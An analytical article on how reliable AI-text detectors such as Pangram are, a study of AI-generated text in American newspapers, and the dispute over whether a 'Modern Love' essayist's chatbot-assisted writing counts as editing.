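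*MixDetect* also found that the score barely changed when one person did ordinary editing on another's text. If that holds for "Modern Love", Jones's cuts and queries are unlikely to explain Pangram's result.

### How often detectors flag human writing

Pangram Labs has published widely different false positive rates. In 2024 Emi and Spero reported 0.001 percent for news and 0.02 percent for creative writing. If news made up the same share of the 4 million documents they held out as of the whole pool, they tested about 71,000 news articles. A rate of 0.001 percent would be less than one of those articles, so the news figure is less precise than it looks. In January 2026 the company reported 0.07 percent for news in several languages, or about 70 of 100,119 articles. That is 70 times the earlier rate, but for a different version of the detector and different articles. Pangram now gives an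 overall rate of about 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percent, and says it varies with the kind of writing.

The false positive rate varies a lot by type of writing. In the January figures, it was zero for 10,495 long pieces of creative writing in English, probably the closest category to a personal essay, but 3.5 percent for poetry, or about 450 of 12,769 poems.

The false-positive rate also depends on which labels count as a flag. The company reported that version 3.0 labeled 1 in 15,000 human-written essays as fully AI-generated, 1 in 7,500 as moderately AI-assisted, and 1 in 700 as lightly AI-assisted. In total, it mislabeled about 0.16 percent of human-written essays, about 25 times the rate for the "fully AI-generated" label alone.

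Independent tests broadly support Pangram's reputation, though they can't confirm a rate as low as 0.01 percent. For the best-known test, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected about 2,000 human-written passages of six kinds, from news articles and novels to résumés, and had four language models write similar ones, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where both work. They then tested three commercial detectors and one open-source model. The Decoder reports that Pangram's rates for both kinds of error were almost zero on medium and long passages, while GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most 1 percent of the longer human texts. The open-source model misclassified up to 78 percent of human texts, according to BFI's research brief *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

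Jabarian and Imas suggest that users of detectors first decide how many false accusations they can tolerate, then choose a tool and a threshold to match. Pangram was the only one of the four detectors that could meet a strict limit of 0.5 percent false positives without becoming less accurate.

A more recent test by Epoch AI, from June 2026, used newer models. It included 495 passages of about 500 words that 99 established authors had published before 2022, divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, or about 4 percent, and 16 of those were fiction. Epoch AI also had three leading models write on similar topics from a short, simple prompt. Pangram flagged all 297 of these passages, GPTZero missed two and Originality.ai missed one.

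The detectors did worse when Epoch AI gave the models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10 percent of these imitations, GPTZero 11 percent and Originality.ai 18 percent. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect. On blogs, probably the closest of the three genres to a personal essay, Pangram missed 4 percent. A contributor could easily give a chatbot five old "Modern Love" columns to imitate, so a "no AI" result is weaker evidence of human writing than the scores on simple prompts suggest.

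A detector that flags none of 495 independent human-written passages could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 0.6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. If it flags none of 2,000, the rate could still be as high as 0.15 percent. Confirming a rate as low as 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 human texts without an error.

Pangram Labs has come close to that number, reporting no false positives for Pangram 4 on 25,996 student essays, including those by students still learning English. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, Emily Bender (2026) replies that researchers in the field treat perfect results as a sign that something may be wrong with the test, such as test data getting into the training data. Bender doesn't show that this happened, but Emi and Spero had already used essays from the same collection in 2024, so the company had had access to them for years. Bender also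 objects that Pangram publishes one error rate at a time, because a program that labels everything as human will never produce a false positive.

The student essays matter because researchers at Stanford tested several detectors on 91 English exam essays in 2023 and reported that they were biased against people writing in a second language. Newer tests of Pangram don't show this bias. Emi and Spero reported no false positives on those 91 essays or on 3,907 others by school students learning English, and a false positive rate of 0.09 percent on 5,600 essays by undergraduates in Asia. However, Pangram (2026) lists fewer false positives on non-native English among the changes in version 3.3, released in May 2026.

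The question came up again in October 2026, when Vara wrote in The Atlantic that the winning story of the Caine Prize, an award for African writing, seemed to be AI-generated. Bender's post responded to that article, and some critics argued that detectors mistake careful, formal African English for AI. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) describes a check by another blogger, who ran 150 articles published in the *Pan African Review* before 2024 through Pangram. It flagged none of them, and the share of flagged articles rose steeply in 2025 and 2026. If the magazine's style were causing the flags, the older articles should have been flagged too. The sample is large enough to rule out a large bias against the magazine's older prose, though not a false positive rate of 1 or 2 percent.

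### From error rates to wrong accusations

People often confuse the false positive rate with the chance that a flagged text is human-written. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, by a romance reader, takes a rate of 1 in 10,000 to mean that a text Pangram flags as AI has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human-written. As with accusations based on style, the actual chance also depends on what share of the texts are AI-generated.

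Suppose that a newspaper receives 1,000 guest essays, that AI wrote 30 of them, and that a detector catches 27 of the 30. A 3 percent share is realistic. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) found that Pangram labeled 10 of 310 guest pieces in three major papers as at least 80 percent AI. The number of the 970 human essays that the detector wrongly flags depends on its false positive rate.

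| False positive rate | Where the rate comes from | Human essays flagged | Share of all flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Pangram's overall figure | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.16% | Any AI label on a human essay, Pangram 3.0 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 0.5% | The strict limit in Jabarian and Imas | 4.9 | 15% |
| 1% | The upper end for GPTZero and Originality.ai on longer texts | 9.7 | 26% |
| 3.8% | Originality.ai in Epoch AI's test | 37 | 58% |

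At a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, the newspaper would wrongly flag about one essay in every 10,000 it received, and almost every flag would be correct. At 1 percent, about a quarter of the writers it flagged would be innocent. An editor who had heard only that a detector was "99 percent accurate" couldn't tell which rate applied. People arguing on X may well be using free detectors with much higher false positive rates than any in the table.

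A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two tools made errors independently and each had a false positive rate of 1 percent, both would flag one human-written essay in 10,000. But detectors learn from similar material, and several may misclassify an essay with an unusual rhythm. Four of the five tools gave some indication of AI in Gilgan's essay, which is stronger evidence than one such result but weaker than four independent ones.

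### Why this does not settle Gilgan's case

The calculation assumes that every essay is either human-written or AI-written, which may not be true of an AI-assisted essay like Gilgan's. It is unclear how much of its wording came from a chatbot, and the accuracy tests by Jabarian and Imas and by Epoch AI don't cover that question because they used texts that were entirely human or entirely AI.

Pangram very rarely gives a purely human essay an AI label of any kind, so its figure of more than 60 percent is some evidence that chatbot phrasing ended up in the essay. Gilgan said only that she copied and pasted nothing, which this doesn't contradict. One of the other detectors found no sign of AI.

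Pangram Labs, Thai and colleagues, and Epoch AI all measure false positives on writing from before ChatGPT, because that is the only writing they can be sure is human. Those rates may not hold for a writer who has absorbed a chatbot's style, and no published rate covers such writers. Pangram Labs acknowledges a related problem, saying it will have to adjust its training as the language changes.

The column's archive could also show whether its style causes false positives. If the version of Pangram that Chakrabarty used flagged none of the 900 or so essays published before ChatGPT, the column's true false positive rate would probably be below about 0.3 percent, and Bauer's explanation would be a much weaker objection to Pangram's result. The test would be valid only if Pangram wasn't trained on those essays, which only the company can check.

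Even if a detector scored perfectly on the archive, the amount of AI wording in Gilgan's essay would still be unknown. The Pew Research Center used a detector on almost half a million webpages in 2026 and, according to Relevant Audience, stated that the results describe rates across large collections and can't label any single document. In a large collection, some errors cancel out and researchers can estimate the rest. A single essay gives them only one result, which they can correct only with other evidence about how the essay was written.

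The most useful evidence would be a draft from before Gilgan consulted the chatbots. Anyone could compare it with the published essay without a detector, and the chat logs would show which changes the chatbots had suggested. Thai and colleagues could train EditLens only because they had the original of every edited text and could measure how much the two differed.

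## How much AI text newspapers have published

Detectors are better at estimating rates across thousands of articles than at judging one essay, and Futurism cited one such estimate in the week of Tuch's post. Landymore wrote that the odds that the Times and other major outlets had published AI-generated articles "seem very high indeed", and Futurism's headline went further, attributing "extensive" AI-generated articles to the Times. Both claims relied on a single audit, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, which Jenna Russell, Mohit Iyyer and six colleagues posted as a preprint in October 2025. It appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, a major computational linguistics conference. The preprint came out five months before Tuch's post, although Landymore thought controversies like the one over Gilgan's essay had inspired the research.

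The audit supports Landymore's sentence but not the headline. Pangram flagged a small share of the Times's articles and probably classed most of those as only partly AI-generated.

### What the researchers counted

The team ran 251,442 articles through Pangram 2.0, in three sets. The largest contains 186,507 articles of all kinds that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. The second contains 44,803 opinion pieces that the Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between August 2022 and September 2025. The third contains the 20,132 articles in the online archives of ten reporters.

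The researchers built the largest set from a list of 6,175 newspaper websites, keeping the ones they could reach that had a working news feed. About twice a week, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from most of these papers. Print-only papers are missing, and a small-town paper with a busy feed can contribute as many articles as a national one. The results therefore describe what newspaper websites publish, which may be quite different from what the average reader sees.

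The researchers reduced Pangram 2.0's labels to three. "Human-written" includes texts that Pangram labeled "unlikely AI", and "AI-generated" includes those it labeled "highly likely AI". "Mixed" also includes those labeled "possibly AI" or "likely AI", so for some articles it may only mean that Pangram's result was uncertain. The researchers' term "AI use" covers any article labeled mixed or AI-generated, and "flagged" means the same here.

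### The 9 percent figure

Pangram flagged 17,059 articles, or 9.1 percent of the largest set. It labeled 5.2 percent of the set AI-generated and 3.9 percent mixed. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reported signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing in one in ten of 10,000 random webpages from July 2026, and American newspapers were close to that level a year earlier.

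Most of the flagged articles came from smaller papers. Pangram flagged 9.3 percent of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7 percent at larger ones. But a minority of small papers with very high rates pull their group's average up. At two papers, Pangram flagged every article in the sample. The median rate per paper was 2.9 percent for the smaller papers and 1.8 percent for the larger ones, and one of the researchers' two statistical tests found no significant difference between the groups. The researchers had circulation figures for only about half the papers, mostly from 2019.

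The share of articles flagged also varied widely by subject and language. Pangram flagged 81 percent of the weather reports at one chain, Advance Publications, which discloses that it uses AI for them. It flagged 31 percent of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, compared with 8 percent of articles in English. The researchers suspected that machine translation might explain this gap, so they had a language model translate 300 English articles into 12 languages and ran Pangram on the translations. Translation made Pangram less likely to flag an article, so it probably isn't the main reason for the higher rate.

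The figure depends so heavily on local weather and a few small papers that it is a poor guide to the Times. Futurism acknowledged that the AI text was mostly in smaller outlets, but its headline mentioned only the Times.

### Disclosure and false claims

In the October 2025 version, the researchers checked 100 flagged articles from different newspapers by hand and found that five disclosed the use of AI. According to Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?*, the disclosures were all in environmental reporting, such as weather forecasts and air-quality alerts. The researchers later doubled the sample to 200 and found seven disclosures, or 3.5 percent, although the abstract of the ACL version still gives the earlier count. Of the 200 newspapers, 12 had a public policy allowing some AI use, two had one banning it, and 186 had none.

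False positives can't explain much of this lack of disclosure, because at Pangram's measured error rate only about two of the 200 articles would be human-written. With some of the mixed articles, a reporter who asked a chatbot to tidy a few paragraphs may not have thought there was anything to disclose, and most of these newspapers had published no rule requiring disclosure of such use.

The ACL version also reports a check for hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or have no basis in the source material. The researchers reviewed 100 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 100 that it had labeled human-written. They found at least one hallucination in 41 of the articles labeled AI-generated and in five of those labeled human-written. Typical examples were invented quotes, wrong statistics and misdated events.

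The multiple is imprecise because the human group had only five such articles, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 20. It is also unclear how much of the difference AI caused, since a newspaper that publishes chatbot text without rewriting it may have too few editors to catch anyone's mistakes. The check excluded mixed articles, so it doesn't show whether people who write with some help from AI make more errors. It also has little bearing on Gilgan's essay, because nobody has accused her of inventing facts.

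### Opinion pages at the three national papers

The opinion pieces are the part of the audit most similar to a column by guest contributors. For summer 2025, the researchers compared 3,420 opinion pieces with 10,129 other articles from the same three newspapers.

| Newspaper | Opinion pieces flagged | Other articles flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 2.94% | 1.80% | 1.6 |
| The Washington Post | 5.51% | 0.55% | 10.0 |
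| The Wall Street Journal | 4.99% | 0.74% | 6.7 |
| All three | 4.56% | 0.71% | 6.4 |

Landymore wrote that opinion pieces at these newspapers were more than six times as likely to contain AI-generated content as newsroom articles. This is true of the three papers combined, but at the Times the ratio was only 1.6. The Times had the lowest rate of the three for opinion pieces and the highest for everything else.

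Even the ratio of 1.6 is uncertain. The combined rate for other articles, 0.71 percent, is so close to the rates at the Post and the Journal that the Times could have supplied at most about 1,300 of the 10,129 articles. Its rate of 1.80 percent therefore represents two dozen flagged articles or fewer. With so few, chance could explain the whole difference between the Times's opinion pieces and its other articles.

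The opinion figures also involve few articles. Pangram flagged 4.56 percent of the three papers' 3,420 opinion pieces, or 156. It labeled 86.5 percent of these mixed, which leaves about 21 labeled AI-generated for the summer. Judging by the rates in the table, the Times published between a fifth and just over a third of the opinion pieces, including 21 to 37 of the flagged ones. If the Times's flagged pieces were split between the two labels in the same proportion as across all three papers, three to five were labeled AI-generated. That is about 4 in every 1,000 of its opinion pieces, and the same calculation gives 2 or 3 in every 1,000 of its other articles.

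Over the full three years, Pangram labeled 0.11 percent of the opinion set as AI-generated, or about 49 pieces at three newspapers. That is too few to call "extensive." Landymore's sentence is true if at least one label at each outlet is correct, and it would be surprising if all of them were wrong. The claim about the Journal no longer depends on a detector, because the investor Stanley Druckenmiller confirmed in August 2026 that he had used AI to write an op-ed there.

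The share of the three papers' opinion pieces that Pangram flagged rose from 0.1 percent in 2022 to 3.4 percent in the first eight and a half months of 2025. At the Times it rose from 0.0 to 2.6 percent. The researchers call the overall change a 25-fold increase, but the 2022 figure comes from about five articles. If Pangram flagged all five by mistake, the true starting rate was zero and the increase can't be expressed as a multiple. It is safer to say that the share rose from almost none to about one opinion piece in 30.

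### Who wrote the flagged pieces

Most of the flagged opinion pieces came from guest contributors. Pangram flagged at least one piece by each of 219 authors, most of them occasional contributors. (The University of Maryland's news story about the research, *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, mistakenly gives 219 as the number of articles, while Pangram's page gives 428.) Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, and many of them had every piece in the set flagged. Long-serving columnists had a rate below 0.5 percent.

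The researchers suggest that guests lack the editorial routines and newsroom support that staff have. Landymore also points to weaker oversight, and adds that the pattern makes the detector more believable, since one would expect to find AI text in outsiders' opinion pieces. This argument is reasonable up to a point, because a detector that made mistakes at random would flag columnists as often as guests. But politicians and executives, or their staff, may write in a smoother and more formulaic way than columnists do, and a detector that confused such prose with a chatbot's would produce the same pattern. The best way to tell these explanations apart is to look at opinion pieces from before ChatGPT.

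### Half the researchers worked for the detector's maker

Four of the eight researchers, including Emi and Spero, worked for Pangram, according to the University of Maryland. Pangram sells AI detectors, so it benefits from a finding that AI text is widespread and hard for readers to notice. The company also publicized the result, and the university based its story partly on the company's news release.

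The researchers checked their results against GPTZero, which agreed with Pangram on 88.2 percent of 1,000 articles. Pangram had labeled 5.2 percent of all articles AI-generated. If the sample was typical, GPTZero would have given the same label to about 4.1 percent of all articles from that group, plus about 1.8 percent that Pangram labeled human. Its total would have been between 6 and 10 percent, depending on how it handled the mixed articles. The finding that AI text is common in American newspapers therefore doesn't depend on using Pangram.

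This is weaker evidence about the national opinion pages. The 1,000 articles were news articles, and the researchers left out mixed articles, the category that includes 86.5 percent of the flagged opinion pieces. The rates are also much lower on the opinion pages. GPTZero flagged 2 percent of the articles that Pangram considered human, so it can't confirm a rate of 2.94 percent with any precision.

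For opinion pieces, the stronger evidence comes from those published before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged only five of the 5,029 in the set from before December 2022, a false positive rate of 0.10 percent. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably no higher than 0.23 percent, and even at that rate only about eight of the 156 pieces flagged in summer 2025 would be mistakes. If the style of politicians and executives confused the detector, it should have flagged many more of the older pieces, which appeared in the same newspapers.

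Pangram also probably wasn't trained on those older pieces, because the opinion set begins in August 2022 and, as of 2024, Pangram's human-written training documents stopped at 2021. The researchers have released links to the articles, so anyone with access to the three newspapers can repeat the test with another detector.

The researchers picked ten reporters who had published before ChatGPT came out and had at least three flagged articles in summer 2025, then collected all of the reporters' work they could find online. Pangram flagged almost nothing from before November 2022, then 15.7 percent of the reporters' articles in 2023, 36.1 percent in 2024 and 40.4 percent in 2025. If a reporter had always written in a way that Pangram mistakes for AI, it would have flagged their older articles too. Individual rates in 2025 ranged from 2 to 90 percent. The overall rate of 40.4 percent isn't an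 estimate for reporters in general, because the researchers chose these ten for having flagged articles.

Neither comparison can rule out that some people have picked up chatbots' habits since 2022 and now write that way without AI. But for this alone to explain the results, occasional contributors would have had to pick up those habits quickly, and columnists hardly at all.

### What a mixed label can mean

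Readers can easily mistake the headline figures for counts of articles that a chatbot wrote. The researchers say they can't infer what part AI played in a mixed article.

The AI passages may be quotations rather than the contributor's own text. In one local news story, the researchers found a quote that an official had apparently produced with AI and sent to the reporter. Pangram labeled that story human-written, but a longer quote could have made it mixed. At least one of the flagged Times pieces is about ChatGPT, so it may well quote the chatbot's replies. Such a piece would count towards the Times's 2.94 percent even if the writer openly identified the quotes as AI text.

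The figures can also be too low. Version 2.0 of Pangram was poor at recognizing AI-edited text, and no detector can identify AI use when a writer asks a chatbot for criticism but does all the rewriting. In a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey cited by the researchers, more than half of the journalists said they used AI to edit their work, and about a third used it to generate text. The survey covered more than 200 journalists in over 70 countries, mostly in poorer parts of the world, so it can't provide a rate for American papers, but it suggests that AI-assisted writing is far more common than text a detector can flag.

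An audit like this can show that AI wording appeared in the opinion pages of the Times, but it can't measure how many contributors used AI the way Gilgan describes.

### Whether the sample included "Modern Love"

The audit didn't include Gilgan's essay, which ran in the autumn, after the researchers had stopped collecting articles in mid-September 2025. "Modern Love" runs outside the Opinion section, so its earlier essays shouldn't be among the 11,862 Times opinion pieces.

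The researchers never mention "Modern Love", but the column published about 13 essays during the three months of collection. A few may have been in the feeds they downloaded and counted among the Times's other articles. Even all 13 would be too few for a useful rate, and they would be a tiny part of a category that is mostly staff reporting.

Neither published rate for the Times fits "Modern Love". The 1.80 percent rate describes articles that mostly come from employees. The 2.94 percent rate covers columnists and editorial writers as well as guests, who are often public figures whom an editor has reason to publish for their position. "Modern Love" contributors are mostly private people who have little chance of acceptance and are judged only on the quality of their essays. That could make them more careful about using a chatbot, or more tempted to use one. Before reading Gilgan's essay,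 one could therefore only guess how likely it was to contain AI text.

### Semafor's count of guest essays

In August 2026 Albergotti published a count that separates guest contributors from staff. Of the 310 guest pieces that the same three newspapers had run in the previous month, Pangram rated ten as at least 80 percent AI and another 40 as partly AI, for a combined 16 percent. Twelve of these 50 pieces ran in the Times, 17 in the Post and, by subtraction, 21 in the Journal. Only one of the Times's twelve reached the 80 percent threshold.

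The audit's 4.56 percent and Albergotti's 16 percent a year later have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. Russell and her colleagues divided by all opinion pieces, including those by columnists, whom Pangram hardly ever flagged, while Albergotti divided by guest pieces alone. The monthly counts are almost the same. In summer 2025 Pangram flagged 156 opinion pieces at the three papers over three months or slightly longer, which is roughly 45 to 52 a month, and Albergotti found 50 in a month.

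The number of opinion pieces published each month doesn't seem to have changed much either. AI News Audit's *Updates* (2025), the change log of the researchers' website, lists 53,138 opinion pieces in June 2026, 8,335 more than in September 2025. If all the additions are new articles, the three papers published about 930 a month, compared with about 1,000 a month in summer 2025. If they were still publishing 930 a month in August 2026, Semafor's 50 would be about 5.4 percent of their opinion pieces, only slightly above the earlier 4.56 percent.

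That comparison is rough, because Albergotti didn't count staff writers and probably used a newer version of Pangram, which may classify the same essay differently from version 2.0. Semafor's 80 percent threshold for "AI" also differs from the audit's rule for "AI-generated". A month is a small sample too, and with ten pieces out of 310, the underlying rate of mostly AI text could be from about 2 to 6 percent. These counts are therefore not enough to show whether AI use among guest contributors grew between the two summers.

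Albergotti's conclusion was almost the opposite of Futurism's headline. He was surprised at how little AI text there was, and guessed that the main reason was chatbots' poor writing, along with some fear of embarrassment. If Pangram was right, 84 percent of the guest pieces contained no detectable AI text. He and Futurism both used Pangram, and their figures are compatible, so they disagree mainly about how much AI text counts as a lot.

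Pangram rated one of the ten pieces, a guest column in the Post, 100 percent AI. Its author told Semafor that the essay came from their own thinking, and that ChatGPT had refined a few arguments and checked the grammar before the Post's editors worked on it. Gilgan describes her own method similarly. The contributor may have understated ChatGPT's role, or ChatGPT may have rewritten the whole text in response to a light request. Semafor counted the column as AI, while its author considered it AI-assisted, so even a very high score needs careful interpretation.

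### Counts since August 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a newer rate for the three opinion sections. The audit's team announced in June 2026 that it had added articles up to 12 June and retested both the recent news and the opinion pieces with Pangram 3.3, but the announcement gives no new percentages. Results from one version of the detector for the whole period would show whether the rate kept rising after summer 2025, without the problems of comparing the audit with Semafor's count.

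*Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Dupré, 2026) reported on 1 December that Pangram had rated more than 70 percent of an opinion essay in the Times as AI-generated. The essay appeared on 25 November, six months after the paper sent freelancers its strict AI rules. Its author denies using AI for it, apart from occasionally accepting spelling and grammar suggestions in email or word-processing software.

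Dupré also tested the contributor's other work. Pangram rated several pieces from 2026 as more than 90 percent AI, and pieces from the 2010s as entirely human. The contributor says anyone's writing changes over that many years, especially after working with many editors. As with the ten reporters, the older articles suggest that Pangram is probably not flagging a lifelong habit, but the contributor's style could have changed recently. Any count that relies on Pangram would include the November essay among the flagged pieces, whether or not its author is telling the truth.

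## April 2026: the writer's account, and whether a chatbot is like an editor

Gilgan's account is the only first-hand evidence of how she wrote the essay. She gave part of it to The Atlantic in March 2026 and most of it to Dupré, in an interview that Futurism published in April. Nobody appears to have published the drafts or chat logs that could confirm or contradict it.

### From memoir to essay

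About fifteen years before the interview, Gilgan tried to write a memoir about the events in the essay. She found it self-pitying and gave it up. A few years ago she returned to them in a novel, and finished the first draft about a year before she spoke to Dupré, which would be around spring 2025. She then distilled the essay from the novel, hoping a piece in the Times would help her find a publisher for the book.

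If the essay grew out of a finished draft, she wrote it in the six months or so before it ran. By then she had been experimenting with chatbots for about a year. The memoir is older than ChatGPT, and the earliest pages of the novel may be too. If any passage in the essay closely follows one of those manuscripts, it would be easy to show that the wording is hers.

### What she asked the chatbots to do

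Gilgan named five products to The Atlantic: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. She told Dupré that she had no favorite and used whichever one was open on a laptop or her phone. The record of their suggestions is therefore probably spread across several services, and even she might struggle to reconstruct it.

The table lists the uses she has described, starting with the ones furthest from the wording of the essay.

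| What she asked for | What a chatbot would supply | Who composed the resulting words |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of everything online about getting into the column | Information | Gilgan |
| Whether a draft sounded histrionic, or blamed only one person | A verdict | Gilgan |
| How to show emotion that readers could relate to | Advice on tone | Gilgan, if she made the changes |
| How best to construct the piece | Advice on structure | Gilgan, who says she did the rewriting |
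| Help to stay on topic in a paragraph or stick to a theme | Comments, or a revised paragraph | Unclear |
| "Correction" | Anything from a comma to a new sentence | Unclear |
| Rephrasing of the kind an editor does, if she meant that she had it | New wording | The chatbot, at least in part |

Gilgan called the chatbots a "first reader" and ran the essay through them repeatedly. In one example she gave, a chatbot told her to focus on a tight story arc, so she started rewriting and rearranging the essay herself.

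The table ranks the uses by who composed the words, not by how much each use changed the essay. Advice about the story arc could affect every paragraph, while a correction might affect one comma.

She denied pasting anything in, and she told Dupré that the chatbots gave her no "new ideas". The second statement doesn't rule out rewording, because a chatbot could rephrase her sentences without adding a new idea.

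### The comparison with an editor

Gilgan told The Atlantic that she had used AI as a "collaborative editor". Landymore saw little distinction between that and a content generator. Gilgan explained more fully to Dupré that AI had not generated content any more than an editor would. She said an editor will realistically rewrite a sentence or two, change the wording and use some synonyms, but won't come up with a sentence alone, and that "it was the same with this".

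She may have meant only that the chatbots, like an editor, never came up with a sentence of their own. Or she may have meant that her whole description of editors applied to the chatbots, in which case they rephrased some of her sentences and she kept the results. The second reading seems more natural, because she had just been talking mostly about how editors rewrite. But people speak loosely in interviews, and Dupré's article records no follow-up question.

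Even the second reading doesn't show how much of the essay the chatbots reworded. "A sentence or two" described what an editor does, presumably in one edit, and Gilgan consulted the chatbots many times. If ten rounds had each left two reworded sentences in the essay, those twenty sentences would make up perhaps a fifth of it. She didn't say how many rounds there were or how many changed any wording, so this only illustrates how small edits can add up.

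She also compared AI to a thesaurus and to using a typewriter instead of a computer. As Dupré pointed out to her, these comparisons are weaker because neither tool can write the essay. Gilgan agreed that AI "could do it all for me" if she were lazy, and said she hoped never to be that lazy. She also said AI can't replace a human editor.

The most important difference, as that exchange shows, is that a chatbot will rewrite an essay as many times as the writer asks, while an editor has limited time and usually leaves a writer's sentences alone unless something is wrong with them. How closely a chatbot resembles an editor therefore depends on what the writer asks for and accepts, and readers can't see either.

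### The case for treating it as ordinary help

One could make a stronger defence than Gilgan did in the interview. Writers have always shown drafts to friends, who say the opening drags or the narrator sounds bitter. They take classes and study the publications they want to write for, as contributors to "Modern Love" did long before ChatGPT. Nobody expects a byline to mention any of this, because the writer decides which advice to take and is responsible for the result.

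Gilgan lived through the events and had already worked on them in two other forms. She says she also chose what to include and did the rewriting herself. Chatbots gave her, at little or no cost, the kind of help that a writer with a good teacher or well-read friends already has.

There is also evidence that AI feedback helps people improve their own writing. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 354 students in an introductory economics course. Teaching assistants commented on the students' essays either unaided or with suggestions from an AI system, which they could use, edit or ignore. The students then revised their drafts themselves. Students whose teaching assistants had AI suggestions produced significantly better revisions, and the gains were larger when the assistants adopted more of the suggestions.

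The trial supports the idea that a language model can give useful advice while the wording remains the student's. It is weaker evidence about a writer working alone, because a person who knew the subject could reject the AI's bad suggestions before they reached the student, whereas Gilgan had to do that herself.

### Defector's objection: fitting an essay to other people's writing

Defector's writer rejects the comparison with an editor because a human editor makes changes based on their own thoughts about what would improve the piece, while a chatbot, especially as Gilgan used it, makes changes based on patterns in other people's writing. The Defector writer thinks Gilgan was using the chatbot to strip out her own voice and game the column's selection process, and sees little difference between that and asking a chatbot to write her story as Daniel Jones would.

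Part of this depends on an uncharitable summary of what Gilgan said. Defector said the chatbots digested earlier essays in the column and detected patterns in them. Gilgan described asking only for a summary of what was online about getting published there. "Every scrap of information" could include old essays, but she didn't mention having them analyzed. Her questions about tone were about her own draft, and a human editor might well ask whether a passage sounds histrionic.

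Like her, other contributors have tailored their essays to Jones's taste. Caren Chesler searched by hand for patterns in other people's writing when she did her paragraph counts. Human editors also learn their trade from other people's writing, and they edit to suit the publication that employs them.

Defector also doubts that an AI can have any idea what makes writing better. Whether or not it can, researchers can test whether its advice is good. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), Rashkin, Clark and colleagues had eight language models comment on about 1,300 very short stories, three quarters of which the researchers had deliberately damaged. They translated some into German and back ten times, swapped two sentences in others, and deleted a sentence from the rest. Three people then rated each of 1,920 comments.

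The best model, GPT-4, scored 0.94 out of 1 for making suggestions specific to the story and 0.83 for suggestions that would improve it. It scored 0.76 for addressing the story's biggest problem, and most of the other models did worse. Raters often disagreed when a model called a story perfect. These models are now old, and stories of a few sentences are far simpler than a personal essay, but the results contradict the claim that a chatbot can offer only generic patterns. They suggest that a chatbot can give sensible feedback but sometimes misses a story's biggest problem.

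Human readers may still give better feedback than chatbots. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarizes a 2024 comparison on 200 secondary school essays, in which trained people gave better feedback than ChatGPT on four of five criteria. It also cites a randomized trial with 259 university students, where AI feedback had a larger effect on organization (a coefficient of 0.31) than on content (0.19). The one piece of advice that Gilgan quoted was about the story arc, which is a matter of organization, and chatbots seem to give that kind of advice fairly well.

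The strongest part of Defector's objection is about sameness. A writer who studies the column on her own will form her own idea of it. If thousands of hopeful writers ask the same few chatbots what Jones wants, many will get nearly the same answer, and their essays may become more alike even if they write every sentence themselves.

Experiments give some support to this. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes a 2024 study by the economists Doshi and Hauser, who found that evaluators rated individual stories as more creative when writers had story ideas from an AI, but that the stories were more like one another. Because the AI supplied ideas, typing every word oneself would not prevent this similarity.

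*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) examines how human editing changes stories written with AI help. The AI's first drafts were more similar to one another than the finished AI-assisted texts were, by 43 percent on measures of meaning and 36 percent on measures of vocabulary. Editing therefore made the stories somewhat more varied, but mainly in their words and phrases. Their narrative structure and style remained more alike than those of stories people wrote without AI.

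The same researchers found that incentives can affect how diverse AI-assisted texts are. In the more constrained of their two tasks, one way of rewarding participants produced significantly more diverse texts than another on six of seven measures of meaning. Gilgan's incentive was to suit a particular column, which would push her towards what it already prints, with or without a chatbot.

None of these studies shows that her essay is less original than it would otherwise have been, because they measure how similar the texts in a group are to one another. A fair test would compare submissions to the column from before and after chatbots became common, and only the Times has those.

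### Livingstone's objection: polishing too early

Livingstone is concerned with what the writer loses. She says her own first drafts about painful subjects rarely go deep enough. She cites the memoirist Melissa Febos, who argues in *Body Work* that the first versions of our stories about ourselves are often simplistic, casting the narrator in a role she wishes she had played or one that others prescribed. Writing and rewriting can lead to a more accurate story, but the process is uncomfortable.

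She gives the example of her own essay about an abortion, which she had planned as a straightforward political statement. As she worked through the memories, she found that her feelings were far more mixed than she had thought, though she still had no regret. The essay took months. She writes that AI would have let her polish the story she had planned and kept her from discovering the other one. She suspects that Gilgan turned to chatbots when the writing was most painful, but acknowledges that she doesn't know what Gilgan felt.

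Dupré's interview appeared after Livingstone's post and gives it some support. Gilgan said she used AI to stay "rational and unemotional" about an emotional subject, which sounds very much like using it to keep the discomfort at a distance.

The same interview also weakens the objection. Livingstone was picturing a writer with a first draft, whereas Gilgan had abandoned a memoir and completed a novel about these events before she began the essay. She may have spent years doing her digging there. She had concluded that the memoir failed because it had too much emotion, so it made sense to want help with restraint. She also asked the chatbots whether she was just making a case against somebody else, so she was already doubting the flattering version of her story, as Febos recommends.

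A chatbot may not have pushed her further, because the models that Rashkin and colleagues tested were poor at detecting omissions. On stories with a deleted sentence, their suggestions for repairing the damage averaged 0.37 out of 1, compared with 0.58 on stories garbled by translation. Livingstone's main complaint is that the essay covers its hardest moments in generalities, and a chatbot with this weakness might well have failed to flag that. A friend who knew Gilgan could have told her that she had left out what happened next, but a chatbot would have lacked that information.

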